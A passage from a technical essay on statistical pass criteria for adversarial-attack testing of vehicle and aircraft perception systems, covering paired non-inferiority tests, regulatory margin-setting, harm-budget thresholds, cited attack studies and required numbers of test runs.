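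Some scenarios will fail even without the attack, and researchers often exclude them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which studies how an attack develops step by step, analyzes only images that each model classified correctly before the attack, so that existing errors are not mistaken for vulnerability. This works for that paper's models, which are 84% to 92% accurate on ordinary images, but the paper cautions that measurements can become misleading when few correctly classified images remain.

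Leaving nominal failures out of a pass verdict is a mistake. System B would fail about 80 of 400 scenarios without an attack, so its score under attack would come from the 320 that are easiest for it. It would also be tested on different scenarios from system A, which would keep about 392. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors* rejects a related measure, the attack success rate, because it cannot distinguish a powerful attack from an already weak detector. The tester should keep every scenario in both calculations and separately report the survival rate among nominal successes to help show the attack's effect.

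Before the first run, the tester should remove scenarios that no system could pass, such as a sign completely hidden behind a lorry, using physical criteria rather than the system's own failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests falsely reject automated vehicles because they create situations that the vehicle's braking and acceleration cannot handle. It also describes tests that are too easy, such as a green light that the car can pass without changing its speed. Such scenarios make the average drop under attack look smaller. If the attack cannot affect the result in half of the scenarios, a 5-point margin tolerates a 10-point drop in the other half.

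### A worked example with 400 scenarios

Suppose that a tester runs 400 scenarios without an attack and then with one, and gets these results.

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without attack | 372 | 20 | 392 |
| Fails without attack | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 376 | 24 | 400 |

Nominal performance is 392/400 = 98.0%, attacked performance is 376/400 = 94.0%, and the drop is 4.0 points. This is within the 5-point margin, but another 400 scenarios from the same conditions would have given a slightly different drop, so the tester needs to know how large the true drop could plausibly be before passing the system.

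Matched pairs also occur in medicine. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, discuss a stroke study in which each patient received a ward round by video link and another in person on the same day, and the investigators recorded whether each assessment was correct. The calculation for such data carries over directly. Let b be the number of scenarios that succeed only without the attack, c the number that succeed only with it, and n the total. Then

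drop d = (b − c) / n = (20 − 4) / 400 = 0.040

standard error = √{[(b + c)/n − d²] / n} = √{[0.060 − 0.0016] / 400} ≈ 0.0121

one-sided 95% upper bound = d + 1.645 × standard error ≈ 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.060.

The standard error measures how much d typically varies by chance, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives one-sided 95% confidence. The results are compatible with a true drop of up to about 6.0 points, so the system fails the 5-point margin even though the measured drop is within it.

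This procedure is a *non-inferiority test*. An ordinary significance test assumes that the attack has no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption, so weak evidence favours the manufacturer. Suppose an attack causes one failure in 20 scenarios. An ordinary test finds no significant effect, yet a system that the attack defeats in 15% of all scenarios has more than a one-in-six chance of failing at most once in 20. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant difference is not evidence that two results are equivalent.

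A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the drop is unacceptable, and the system passes only if the data contradict it:

H₀: p₀ − p₁ ≥ M (the drop is too large)

H₁: p₀ − p₁ < M (the drop is acceptable)

The tester rejects H₀ at the 5% level if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop lies below M. If the true drop in the example were exactly 5 points, a test of this size would still show 4.0 points or less about one time in five, and the manufacturer needs a result that would occur at most one time in twenty. Failing means that the manufacturer has not shown the drop to be below 5 points. The true drop could well be 3 points, and a larger test might settle the matter. A pass does not prove that the drop is below 5 points either. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes such a verdict as a decision with a controlled error rate, but the error rate is controlled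 only if the method's assumptions hold.

The comparison with the floor also needs a confidence bound. In the example, the one-sided 95% lower bound for performance under attack is about 92%, so the system meets a 90% floor. When a system must pass several conditions, testing each at the 5% level keeps the risk of false acceptance at about 5% or less, because an unacceptable system would have to pass the test for at least one condition it does not meet. However, each added condition increases the risk of false rejection.

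The standard error depends on b and c, but not on how many of the other scenarios failed in both runs and how many succeeded in both. Pairing therefore helps most when the system has many failures unrelated to the attack. With 400 separate scenarios for each condition, the upper bound in the example would have been 6.3 points instead of 6.0. But if 76 scenarios had failed in both runs instead of 4, with 300 succeeding in both, separate samples would have given a bound of 8.8 points, while the paired bound would have stayed at 6.0.

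This assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. Hundreds of frames from one approach to one sign are correlated, so counting each frame as a pair would make the bound far too tight. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) extends the paired non-inferiority test to such clustered data.

Two technical choices can change the verdict. One is the method for calculating the bound. The formula above is the simplest, but statisticians often prefer a method by Tango, which estimates the standard error on the assumption that the true drop equals the value being tested. With the terms given in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Tango's method yields an upper bound of 6.2 points, so the system fails either way. But if the attack had caused 16 failures instead of 20, the system would have passed by the simple formula, with a bound of 4.8 points, and failed by Tango's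 method, with a bound of 5.1.

The other choice is how to count the four scenarios that succeed only under attack. On a test track, small differences between runs can make a borderline approach succeed or fail, and subtracting c from b cancels this out. There is no such variation when the tester alters recorded images and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. An attacker can also leave a sign unaltered, so an image that the system misreads unaltered should then count as a failure under attack too. Attacked performance is then 372/400 = 93.0%, and the measured drop is 5.0 points, with an upper bound of 6.8 points.

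### How medical regulators justify a margin

The tester can use statistics to check whether the drop is below 5 points, but not to decide whether 5 points is the right margin. Medical regulators have dealt with a similar question for decades, because it is often unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective drug exists. A manufacturer then has to show that its new drug is not much worse than the existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) separates two quantities. M₁ is the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. M₂ is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M₁.

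Reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, is an example. Earlier trials suggested that the older drug streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points. The lower confidence bound was 2.1 points, which became M₁. The FDA judged on clinical grounds that a new drug should lose no more than half of M₁, so M₂ was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths larger than M₂, and the FDA approved reteplase.

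In an attack test, the nominal run corresponds to the existing drug and the attacked run to the new one. The placebo would be the same car without the perception function. If a sign recognition system helps drivers obey 6% more speed limits, losing this gain leaves them no better off than without the system, so the margin has to be well below it. The comparison is imperfect because a placebo does nothing, while a perception system under attack can cause harm. A car that reads a 35 mph limit as 85 may be more dangerous than one that cannot read signs. The benefit of the function is therefore an upper limit for the margin, and how far below it the margin should be depends on how much harm wrong outputs do.

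The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is more explicit about bad justifications. It accepts a percentage of the existing drug's effect as a safeguard when the aim is to show that a new drug works at all, but not as proof that the loss of effect is tolerable for patients. If the existing drug is very effective, losing a large part of its effect may still be unacceptable. By the same reasoning, saying that a system keeps 95% of its performance is not enough to justify a retention ratio of 0.95, because the justification also has to cover what happens in the other cases.

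EMA also says that if ruling out a meaningful loss would take more patients than a company can feasibly enroll, the company should acknowledge this rather than choose a wider margin that it can achieve. The same applies to a carmaker that can afford only 100 track runs.

The two regulators differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA says they may, if the new drug proves to have an important one, such as better safety. EMA does not let companies widen the margin based on assumed advantages when they plan a trial, and wants those advantages weighed afterwards, once the data have confirmed them. EMA's stricter rule suits perception systems better. Otherwise a manufacturer could claim a wide margin because its system prevents many ordinary accidents, without having shown that it does.

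Both regulators worry about trials that cannot detect a difference. Careless work tends to hide differences between treatments, which hurts the company in a conventional trial but helps it in a non-inferiority trial. Similarly, a badly printed sticker or a search stopped too early weakens the attack in a robustness test, so performance drops only slightly and the system passes easily. Where ethics permit, EMA prefers adding a placebo group to check whether the trial detects the known effect of the existing drug. Robustness testers can do a similar check without the ethical problem, by running the same attack on a network they know to be vulnerable. If that network's performance hardly falls, they should discard the test.

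Medicine also has a precedent for a 5-point margin in image recognition. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares screening with and without an AI system as the second reader of each X-ray. The investigators set the margin in advance and applied it separately to sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Applying a margin separately to each measure also makes sense for cars, although the 5-point figure does not transfer. A sign detector can miss real signs or report signs that don't exist, and an average over both could hide a serious loss in one.

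### The performance-drop method in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3

The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical robustness assessment uses a version of the margin. Under clause 7, the developer measures performance the same way in expected and unexpected conditions and subtracts one result from the other. The system counts as robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. This rule has no floor, so system B would count as robust with a 5-point threshold. That fits the draft's definition of robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance, whatever that level is.

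The rule also uses the measured drop rather than an upper bound on it. The system in the 400-scenario example, with a measured drop of 4.0 points, would meet a 5-point threshold but fail the non-inferiority test. As written, the rule doesn't require a developer to calculate uncertainty, however small the test.

The method doesn't require pairs either. Clause 8 distinguishes *minimal pairs*, which differ only in the condition under test, from two separate datasets, which may differ in size and source. According to ISO/IEC, developers more commonly use separate datasets to measure performance drops. They more commonly use minimal pairs for a different method, which measures the share of test cases where the system does not respond to a disturbance as it should. Separate datasets make sense where ISO/IEC considers the drop method especially useful, which is when a system meets data from outside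 its intended domain. For example, a tester can't produce an exact Austrian counterpart of every recording of a German speaker. But an attack starts from an existing sign or image, so the tester nearly always has both versions.

The method that counts inappropriate responses has to require the correct output. If the developer defines the right response as an unchanged output, a classifier that reads every sign as a 50 km/h limit gets a perfect score. The draft's short passage on adversarial robustness avoids this problem by measuring the misclassification rate under attack, which is 1 − p₁, so a limit on that rate sets a floor on p₁. Although the draft doesn't tell developers to do so, they could therefore build a floor and a margin from its own methods, add minimal pairs and an upper bound, and still comply with it.

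### Who should set the margin, and when

The manufacturer should propose the margin because it knows how the rest of the car uses the perception output, for example whether the braking function can tolerate a few misread frames. It should also explain what happens in the scenarios that the system loses. But the manufacturer benefits from a wide margin, and other road users bear much of the risk. EMA recommends consulting outside experts and patient representatives about what loss is acceptable, especially when evidence is sparse. For perception systems, this would mean consulting accident researchers and representatives of pedestrians and cyclists, with the approval authority making the final decision. The laboratory that runs the attacks can advise on what a test of a given size can detect, but it has no special insight into how much harm is acceptable.

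The margin should be final before the test, as should the confidence level, the method for the bound and the treatment of nominal failures. Otherwise a manufacturer that fails on the margin could switch to a limit on the retention ratio. In the example, the measured ratio is 0.959, which clears a limit of 0.95. EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards because it is difficult to show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* also recommends registering one main attack budget in advance or correcting for the number of comparisons, since a developer who tries five budgets and reports the best result has had five chances to pass.

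The one good reason to change a margin later is that nominal performance differs from what was expected. This happened in OVIVA, a trial comparing oral with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. According to Quartagno and colleagues, the investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would have accepted 10% with the oral drugs, but the actual failure rate was 12.5%. Keeping the 5-point difference would have set the limit at 17.5%, and keeping the twofold ratio would have set it at 25%. The investigators chose 20%. Quartagno and colleagues warn that such changes increase the risk of false acceptance unless the analysis corrects for them. They recommend choosing in advance a curve that gives a margin for every possible baseline.

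*The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* describes a trial called D3 whose margin depended on the percentage of patients on standard treatment who had the unwanted outcome: 5 percentage points if 1% did, 8 if 5% did, and 10 from 9% upwards. A schedule for perception systems should instead keep the margin constant or narrow it as nominal performance falls. The maker of a new drug cannot influence how well the old one works, but a carmaker controls its system's nominal performance, and a margin that widened as that performance fell would reward the carmaker for a worse system. The schedule should also specify the level below which a system fails the test on nominal performance alone.

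## How can an acceptable level of harm set the threshold?

The 90% floor used so far is an arbitrary round number. A tester who can say how much harm is tolerable can instead calculate a floor by working out the share of attacked encounters in which the system may fail without exceeding that harm. The arithmetic is short, but it requires knowing how often attacks occur, which nobody knows.

### From a harm budget to a failure rate

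The calculation needs three quantities. The *harm budget* is the highest rate of harm from attacks that someone has decided to accept, for example per hour of driving. An attack encounter is one approach to a manipulated sign or other object. The last quantity is the probability that a failure, as the test defines it, leads to harm. Then

permitted failure rate = harm budget / (rate of attack encounters × probability that a failure causes harm).

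Take some invented numbers. The budget is 1 harmful event in 100 million hours, a car meets an attack once in 100,000 hours, and 1 failure in 10 causes harm. The system may then fail in

10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁵ × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%, of attacked encounters,

which puts the floor at 99%. If attacks are ten times as common, the permitted failure rate is 0.1% and the floor 99.9%. The system in the earlier example with 400 scenarios cleared a 90% floor, but it failed in 6% of attacked scenarios, six times what even the more generous calculation allows.

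Accident statistics are the usual starting point for setting an acceptable level of harm. European Commission Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted, gave an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. That is close to the rate for human drivers. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) use British statistics to estimate a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour driven.

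The Commission's figure covers deaths from every cause, including ice, brake failures and ordinary perception errors, so only part of it can go into the formula as the limit for attacks on perception. Allotting a tenth to attacks would give the 10⁻⁸ used in the example. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, that rate would mean three to four deaths a year. Whether the public would accept that many deaths from sabotage, even in a fleet that is safer overall, is a political question.

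Myers and Saigol use almost the same formula for ordinary driving. They divide the tolerable rate of an outcome by the *exposure*, or how often a type of situation arises, to get the share of test cases allowed to end in that outcome. They don't need a separate probability of harm because they score the outcome itself on a severity scale, such as the four levels of ISO 26262, which range from cosmetic damage to life-threatening or fatal injury. They apply the tolerable rate to each type of situation separately, so if a regulator distinguishes 50 types, the total rate could be 50 times what was intended unless the rate for each is correspondingly small. They also exclude malicious actions, so they don't address what exposure means when somebody creates the situation on purpose.

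### Attackers choose when and where to strike

The formula uses a steady average rate of attacks, but a single attacker can raise the rate suddenly, and a year of quiet data would not predict the increase. In the fleet of a million cars, one encounter in 100,000 hours means ten encounters a day. If someone puts a sticker on a single sign that 90 of those cars pass every day, the total rises to 100 encounters a day, and the permitted failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1% even though the cars haven't changed.

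The probability that a failure causes harm also varies. Perhaps 1 missed stop sign in 10 causes harm on average, but 1 in 2 does at junctions where a hedge hides the crossing traffic. An attacker who wants to cause a crash will pick those junctions, which cuts the permitted failure rate by another factor of five. The attacker will also favour the light and angle at which the network is weakest. Multiplying averages over all roads therefore understates the harm when an attacker selects the bad combinations.

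Security engineers already work without attack statistics. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a developer can rate an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity it would take. The rating reflects real differences between attacks, since far more people can print a sticker than can get write access to a car's image data. But it is a category such as "high" or "medium", and the formula requires a number. A developer could assign one encounter in 100,000 hours to "high" and one in a million to "medium", but moving an attack down one category would then relax the threshold tenfold, and the choice of category would rest mostly on judgement. Ratings also go out of date, because an attack becomes easier once someone publishes a working pattern that others can print.

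The other reply is to assume that the attack occurs. The encounter rate then drops out, and the formula becomes

permitted failure rate = tolerable probability of harm per attacked encounter / probability that a failure causes harm.

The invented budget and encounter rate already implied such a tolerance, because 10⁻⁸ divided by 10⁻⁵ is 1 in 1,000. Anyone who accepted both numbers also accepted harm in one of every 1,000 attacked encounters, perhaps without noticing. It seems better to ask for that figure directly. An accident researcher can judge it without forecasting how often attacks will happen, and the threshold does not change when a new sticker raises the encounter rate. The drawback is that the threshold no longer limits total harm, so if attacks become 100 times as common, the harm from them also increases 100-fold.

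A tester can recover some of this by running the original formula backwards. In the 400-scenario example, the confidence bound left room for a failure rate of up to 8%. With the budget of 10⁻⁸ and harm in 1 failure in 10, the system stays within budget only if

encounter rate ≤ 10⁻⁸ / (0.08 × 0.1) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one encounter in 800,000 hours. For the fleet of a million cars, that is little more than one encounter a day. Nobody can prove that the real rate is lower, but people can argue about whether it is, and the manufacturer can watch for evidence that it isn't.

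On balance, the conditional version seems the better basis for a pass threshold, with a stricter tolerance for attacks that take little skill than for those that need a laboratory. The feasibility rating then helps to choose the tolerance, and a rough category may be good enough for that. The break-even encounter rate belongs next to the pass or fail result, because it is the number that later events can contradict.

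### Pai's derivation for an aircraft warning system

Aviation has more practice in deriving equipment requirements from an acceptable level of harm, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends this to a neural network. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network detects "No Entry" signs, which mark areas that aircraft must not enter. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew and can also brake, but Pai considers only the warning. The derivation has five steps.

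1. *Rate the harm.* Pilots look out for these signs themselves, so a missing warning removes a second layer of protection, not the only one. The safety assessment that Pai adapts therefore calls the failure "minor". US guidance allows failures of this class at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

2. *Divide the budget.* A fault tree shows which failures of which components would lead to a missing or false warning, and gives each component a share of the permitted rate. Missed signs get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 in 10,000. This is the division by encounter rate again, but for signs that airports install on purpose and anyone can count.

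3. *Count the chances to see the sign.* The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, which uses up 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The system analyses 12 images in its detection window.

4. *Choose a confirmation rule.* The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.

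5. *Solve for the miss rate per image.* Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent,

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This probability equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images.

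If the network misses 10% of images, the formula gives a system miss rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the one sign in 5,000 that the objective allows. The network can miss images this often mainly because the system needs only a set number of detections to confirm a sign. On Pai's graph, the permitted miss rate per image is about 18% if five detections are required and about 9% if seven are. Requiring fewer detections would presumably cause more false warnings. Pai leaves those out and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

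Pai also calculates how many test images are needed for the measured miss rate to be close to the true one. The tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. If the chance of exceeding it is to be 1 in 1,000, a general inequality gives a minimum of 26,393 independent images. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data, and Pai expects other methods to need fewer images.

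The aircraft requirement is far better supported than the 90% figure in the German traffic sign audit, although the two numbers are the same. Anyone who thinks the aircraft requirement is too lax can identify the step they think is wrong: the severity class, the two signs per flight, the confirmation rule, or the assumption that the images are independent.

### What one patch does to the derivation

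That last assumption is false because all 12 images come from a single approach, as Pai acknowledges. Pai argues that the independent model serves only to define the requirement, and that random failure lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. Testers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated images.

The defence works only if they verify the right requirement. Suppose the network misses a patched sign in 10% of images on average. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all 12 images is 0.1¹², or 1 in a trillion. If the patch either defeats the network throughout an approach or has no effect, that probability is 10%. The table applies Pai's rule to this all-or-nothing pattern and two others, with an average miss rate of 10% per image in every row.

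| How the misses fall | All 12 images missed | 7 or more missed, so no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 1 in a trillion | 0.005% |
| 1 approach in 100 lost completely, independent misses in the others | 1% | 1.0% |
| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly 7 misses in some approaches, none in the others | 0 | 17% |

All four networks meet the per-image requirement, but only the one with independent misses meets Pai's objective of 0.02%. In the second row, a patch that works in one approach out of 100 puts the system at 50 times that objective. The last row is the worst case for a 10% average, because an attacker has to spoil only seven images to suppress the warning and gains nothing by spoiling the other five.

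When an attack is possible, a score per image cannot replace a score per approach to a sign. Pai's list of requirements includes the objective itself, that the system must miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, and this requirement remains valid whatever the pattern of misses. But testers have to measure it directly, counting each whole approach as one trial.

Pai's derivation does not cover deliberate attacks. It assumes that nothing adversarial enters the image stream during pre-processing and leaves robustness for later work, but Pai suggests splitting the tolerable error into a part for lack of robustness and a part for ordinary mistakes. With the numbers above, ordinary misses, if independent, use up 0.5 of the permitted 2 failures in 10,000, leaving 1.5 for attacks. Even if every altered sign went undetected, the system would meet its objective as long as attackers had altered fewer than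 about 1 in 6,700 of the signs that aircraft pass. That may be a safe assumption inside an airport fence, but a road authority could hardly promise it. The split therefore relies on the same unstable statistic as the harm-budget formula, which is how often altered signs occur.

### Perception scores and what the vehicle does

The formula also needs the probability that a failure causes harm, which depends on what the rest of the vehicle does with a wrong output. Most published attack studies don't measure this. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues) surveyed 23 papers from 2017 to 2021 that attacked camera-based detection in self-driving cars. Twenty of them tested the perception component without connecting it to the rest of a driving system.

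PASS is a simulation platform that links complete driving software to a simulated car and road, lets researchers insert an attack, and records collisions and broken traffic rules. Hu and colleagues used it for two public hacking competitions. In one challenge, teams designed a patch for the side of a truck to hide the truck from the car, so that the car would drive into it. The car had a detector and also a *tracker*, which follows objects from frame to frame and bridges occasional gaps. A patch that fooled the detector over 60% of the time still failed to cause a crash, because the tracker kept following the truck. Only a few entries hid the truck in enough consecutive frames. Hu and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attack on the detector alone may succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect tracking.

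Competition entries are not a representative sample of attacks, and most teams were probably learning as they went. But the result shows how much the outcome depends on the software that processes the detector's output. Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 would have done much worse against the same patch. If 60% of images are misses and the misses are independent, the rule fails to confirm the object about two times in three.

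Perception scores can also understate the danger. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for perception errors that score well but still make a car crash. They introduced errors into a simulator's correct list of surrounding vehicles, without altering any images, and passed the result through a tracker to a *planner*, the software that decides where the car should go. They tested two planners in five situations, such as overtaking a parked car or turning left across oncoming traffic.

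The team first tuned the system until it survived 100 random samples of a leading detector's typical errors in each situation. Their search then found a vehicle whose complete disappearance caused a collision, and narrowed down the shortest disappearance that still caused one. Next, it restored detections at random and added small errors of position and direction, keeping a change if the detection score, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect, rose and the car still crashed. In the left turn, the car crashed with one missed detection against 389 correct ones, an average position error of 6 centimetres and a detection score of 0.98. Most of the errors that the search found scored above the 99th percentile of what that detector achieves on ordinary recordings.

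The results varied between situations. When the car followed another in its lane, the highest-scoring failure reached only 0.81, with 148 missed detections. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash. Sadeghi and colleagues also wrote the errors directly into the planner's input, so they did not show that any sticker or projected image could produce them. Their work shows that a crash can occur despite a high detection score, so the probability of harm cannot be derived from that score alone. It does not show how often high scores and crashes occur together.

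A perception test can get closer to the vehicle without including all of it, by asking whether the output arrives in time. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, do this for a stop sign. The authors, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add the distance that a car covers before it reacts to the distance it needs for braking:

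stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

with the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f between tyre and road. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second and friction of 0.75, the answer is about 26 metres. On wet asphalt with friction of 0.25 it is about 51. For their tests they set the limit at 25.55 metres. By that point, the average confidence of five detection networks had to reach 0.75, and it then had to stay there.

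Vassilev and colleagues ran 972 simulated scenarios and then 1,056 harsher ones, with different weather and with objects or alterations that made the sign harder to recognise. In clear weather, a sign with altered colour, contrast and texture produced an average confidence of about 0.65 at 40 metres, 0.15 at 32 metres and 0.40 at the stopping distance, so that scenario failed. A parked ambulance that partly hid the sign reduced confidence further, to practically zero at the stopping distance, and confidence passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 metres in one second, so it would be level with the sign by the time it began to brake, yet a test limited to the last 13 metres would rate the same networks highly.

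The criterion still has weaknesses. The 0.75 follows common research practice, not an estimate of harm. The five networks were trained on general photographs, and no production car averages their outputs in this way. The team also used the dry-road distance for the heavy-rain scenarios, although by their own formula a car may need twice that distance in such rain. But the criterion is right to count a detection only if the vehicle can still act on it, and a tester can check this from recorded outputs without causing a crash.

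In the harm-budget formula, using the same level for the failure rate and the probability of harm matters more than which level the tester measures. Suppose that when the detector loses a sign, the tracker or the map compensates in half of the cases and the car runs the sign in the other half. If 1 in 5 of the signs that the car runs leads to harm, the probability of harm is 1 in 10 per detector failure and 1 in 5 per sign run. With the budget and encounter rate given at the start, the detector may fail in 1% of attacked approaches, or the car may run the sign in 0.5%. A tester who measures how often the car runs the sign but applies the 1-in-10 figure counts the effect of the tracker and map twice and sets the threshold at 1%, double what it should be.

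Manufacturers should also use failures caused by an attack to estimate the probability of harm. A tracker's rescue rate estimated from ordinary, scattered misses will be far too high for a sticker that works throughout the approach.

### When a single failure is enough

Perhaps some failures should have no permitted rate. Myers and Saigol distinguish *prescriptive* criteria, under which one violation fails the whole system, from *risk-based* criteria, which limit how often an undesirable outcome may occur. They developed the scheme for MUSICC, a British project that built a scenario database for approving automated vehicles.

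A prescriptive criterion applies where the right behaviour is clear. If every other road user behaves reasonably, the vehicle must not cause a collision and must obey the traffic rules, and a single breach in any scenario points to a design flaw. A risk-based criterion applies where even a good vehicle will sometimes do badly, for example when another driver swerves into its path. Each run is then given only a severity level, and the vehicle passes or fails based on many runs of the same type of situation. The limit covers outcomes of a given severity or worse, so a vehicle that repeatedly leaves too small a safety margin can't improve its result by crashing instead.

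It's unclear which category a sticker on a stop sign belongs in. Read literally, the scheme would fail the system at the first successful attack, because the other road users are behaving reasonably and the vehicle has run a stop sign. Every system would probably fail under that rule, given a strong attack and enough attempts. But the reasoning behind the risk-based category fits the sticker quite well, since whoever placed it behaved unreasonably and no design can prevent every bad outcome.

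A sensible approach might treat most attacked scenarios as risk-based, with the permitted failure rate taken from the formula, and keep prescriptive rules for a short list. The list could include attacks that have been public for years and cost almost nothing, such as the strip of tape that fooled a Tesla. A manufacturer whose system still fails that test has ignored a known flaw, and an average over hundreds of other scenarios shouldn't hide it. The list could also include responses that are indefensible regardless of the camera's output, such as speeding up towards a pedestrian whom another sensor has detected. The list can only supplement the statistical test, because developers could train for any fixed set of attacks.

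Myers and Saigol also show that the risk-based part is hard to apply when the tolerable rate is tiny. Their example allows a severe outcome in 1 of 10 million runs. A vehicle exactly at that limit would have a 0.37 probability of completing 10 million simulated runs without a severe outcome, so a perfect record does not demonstrate safety. Two severe outcomes would not demonstrate that a vehicle is unsafe either, because a vehicle at the limit has a 0.26 probability of two or more. Myers and Saigol instead give 0.18, the probability of exactly two, but the test requires the probability of two or more, and the conclusion is the same with either figure. Where serious outcomes are too rare to measure, they suggest measuring less serious ones, on the assumption that minor and major accidents rise and fall together. That assumption could fail if an attacker aims to cause major accidents.

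An acceptable rate is easier to demonstrate in an attack test than in ordinary driving. Dangerous situations in ordinary driving are common and almost always end well, so the tester has to demonstrate a rate of one in many millions. In an attack test, the tester creates the encounter, so the budget of 1 in 100 million hours becomes a limit of 1% of attacked approaches, or 0.1% if attacks are more frequent. A laboratory can measure rates of that size, though showing 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many runs as showing 1%.

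## How many test scenarios are enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of attacked approaches, a tester needs 299 runs without a single failure. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. In general, the number of runs needed depends on the highest acceptable failure rate, the tolerated risk of accepting a system that exceeds it, the desired probability that a good enough system passes (the power), and an estimate of the system's true failure rate.

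Test plans often end testing at a coverage target, such as one run for every combination of speed, distance and light. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage shows which situations the tester has tried but not how often the system will fail. They want the stopping rule to depend on the remaining risk that assessors will accept, measured as the probability of failure in one scenario drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet. In an attack test, the scenario is drawn from the attacked scenarios that the verdict should cover.

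### Tests that allow no failures

Let p be the limit on the failure rate, so that a 95% floor means p = 0.05. If the runs are independent and a system fails each one with probability p, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Such a system is only just unacceptable, and the tester wants it to pass with a probability of at most α, the tolerated risk of false acceptance. Hence

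(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the result is 58.4, so the test needs 59 runs. At a confidence level (1 − α) of 95%, 3/p is a good approximation of the number of runs needed.

| Limit on the failure rate | Runs at 90% confidence | Runs at 95% | Runs at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

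Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% cuts the risk of false acceptance to a fifth and requires only about 50% more test runs, whereas making the failure-rate limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many. People use 95% mostly out of habit, and 99% seems a reasonable choice where a failure could kill someone.

### The cost to good systems

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs for a given limit and confidence, but many good systems fail it. A system with a true failure rate of 2% is well within a 5% limit, but its chance of completing 59 runs without a failure is only 0.98⁵⁹ = 30%.

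A longer test can allow some failures at the same risk of false acceptance. The tester chooses the smallest number of runs for which a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, the test needs 93 runs to allow one failure and 124 to allow two.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 2% | Passes if true rate is 4% |
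|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 11% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 12% |
| 6 | 234 | 99% | 81% | 17% |

Researchers commonly plan for a power of 80%. That takes 124 runs if the true failure rate is 1% and 234 if it is 2%. The number rises to roughly 600 at 3% and roughly 2,700 at 4%, because the tester then has to distinguish 4% from 5%. A manufacturer can shorten the test a great deal by building a system that is much better than required. The expected failure rate affects only the risk of false rejection, so a manufacturer that underestimates it mainly increases the chance that its own acceptable system fails the test.

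Myers and Saigol consider presuming that a vehicle is safe until the results show otherwise. That presumption would avoid most of this testing but, as in an ordinary significance test, a small sample would favour the manufacturer. A system with six failures in 59 runs would still pass a 5% failure limit, because a system that fails exactly 5% of the time would do at least that badly about 7% of the time.

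### From a result to an interval

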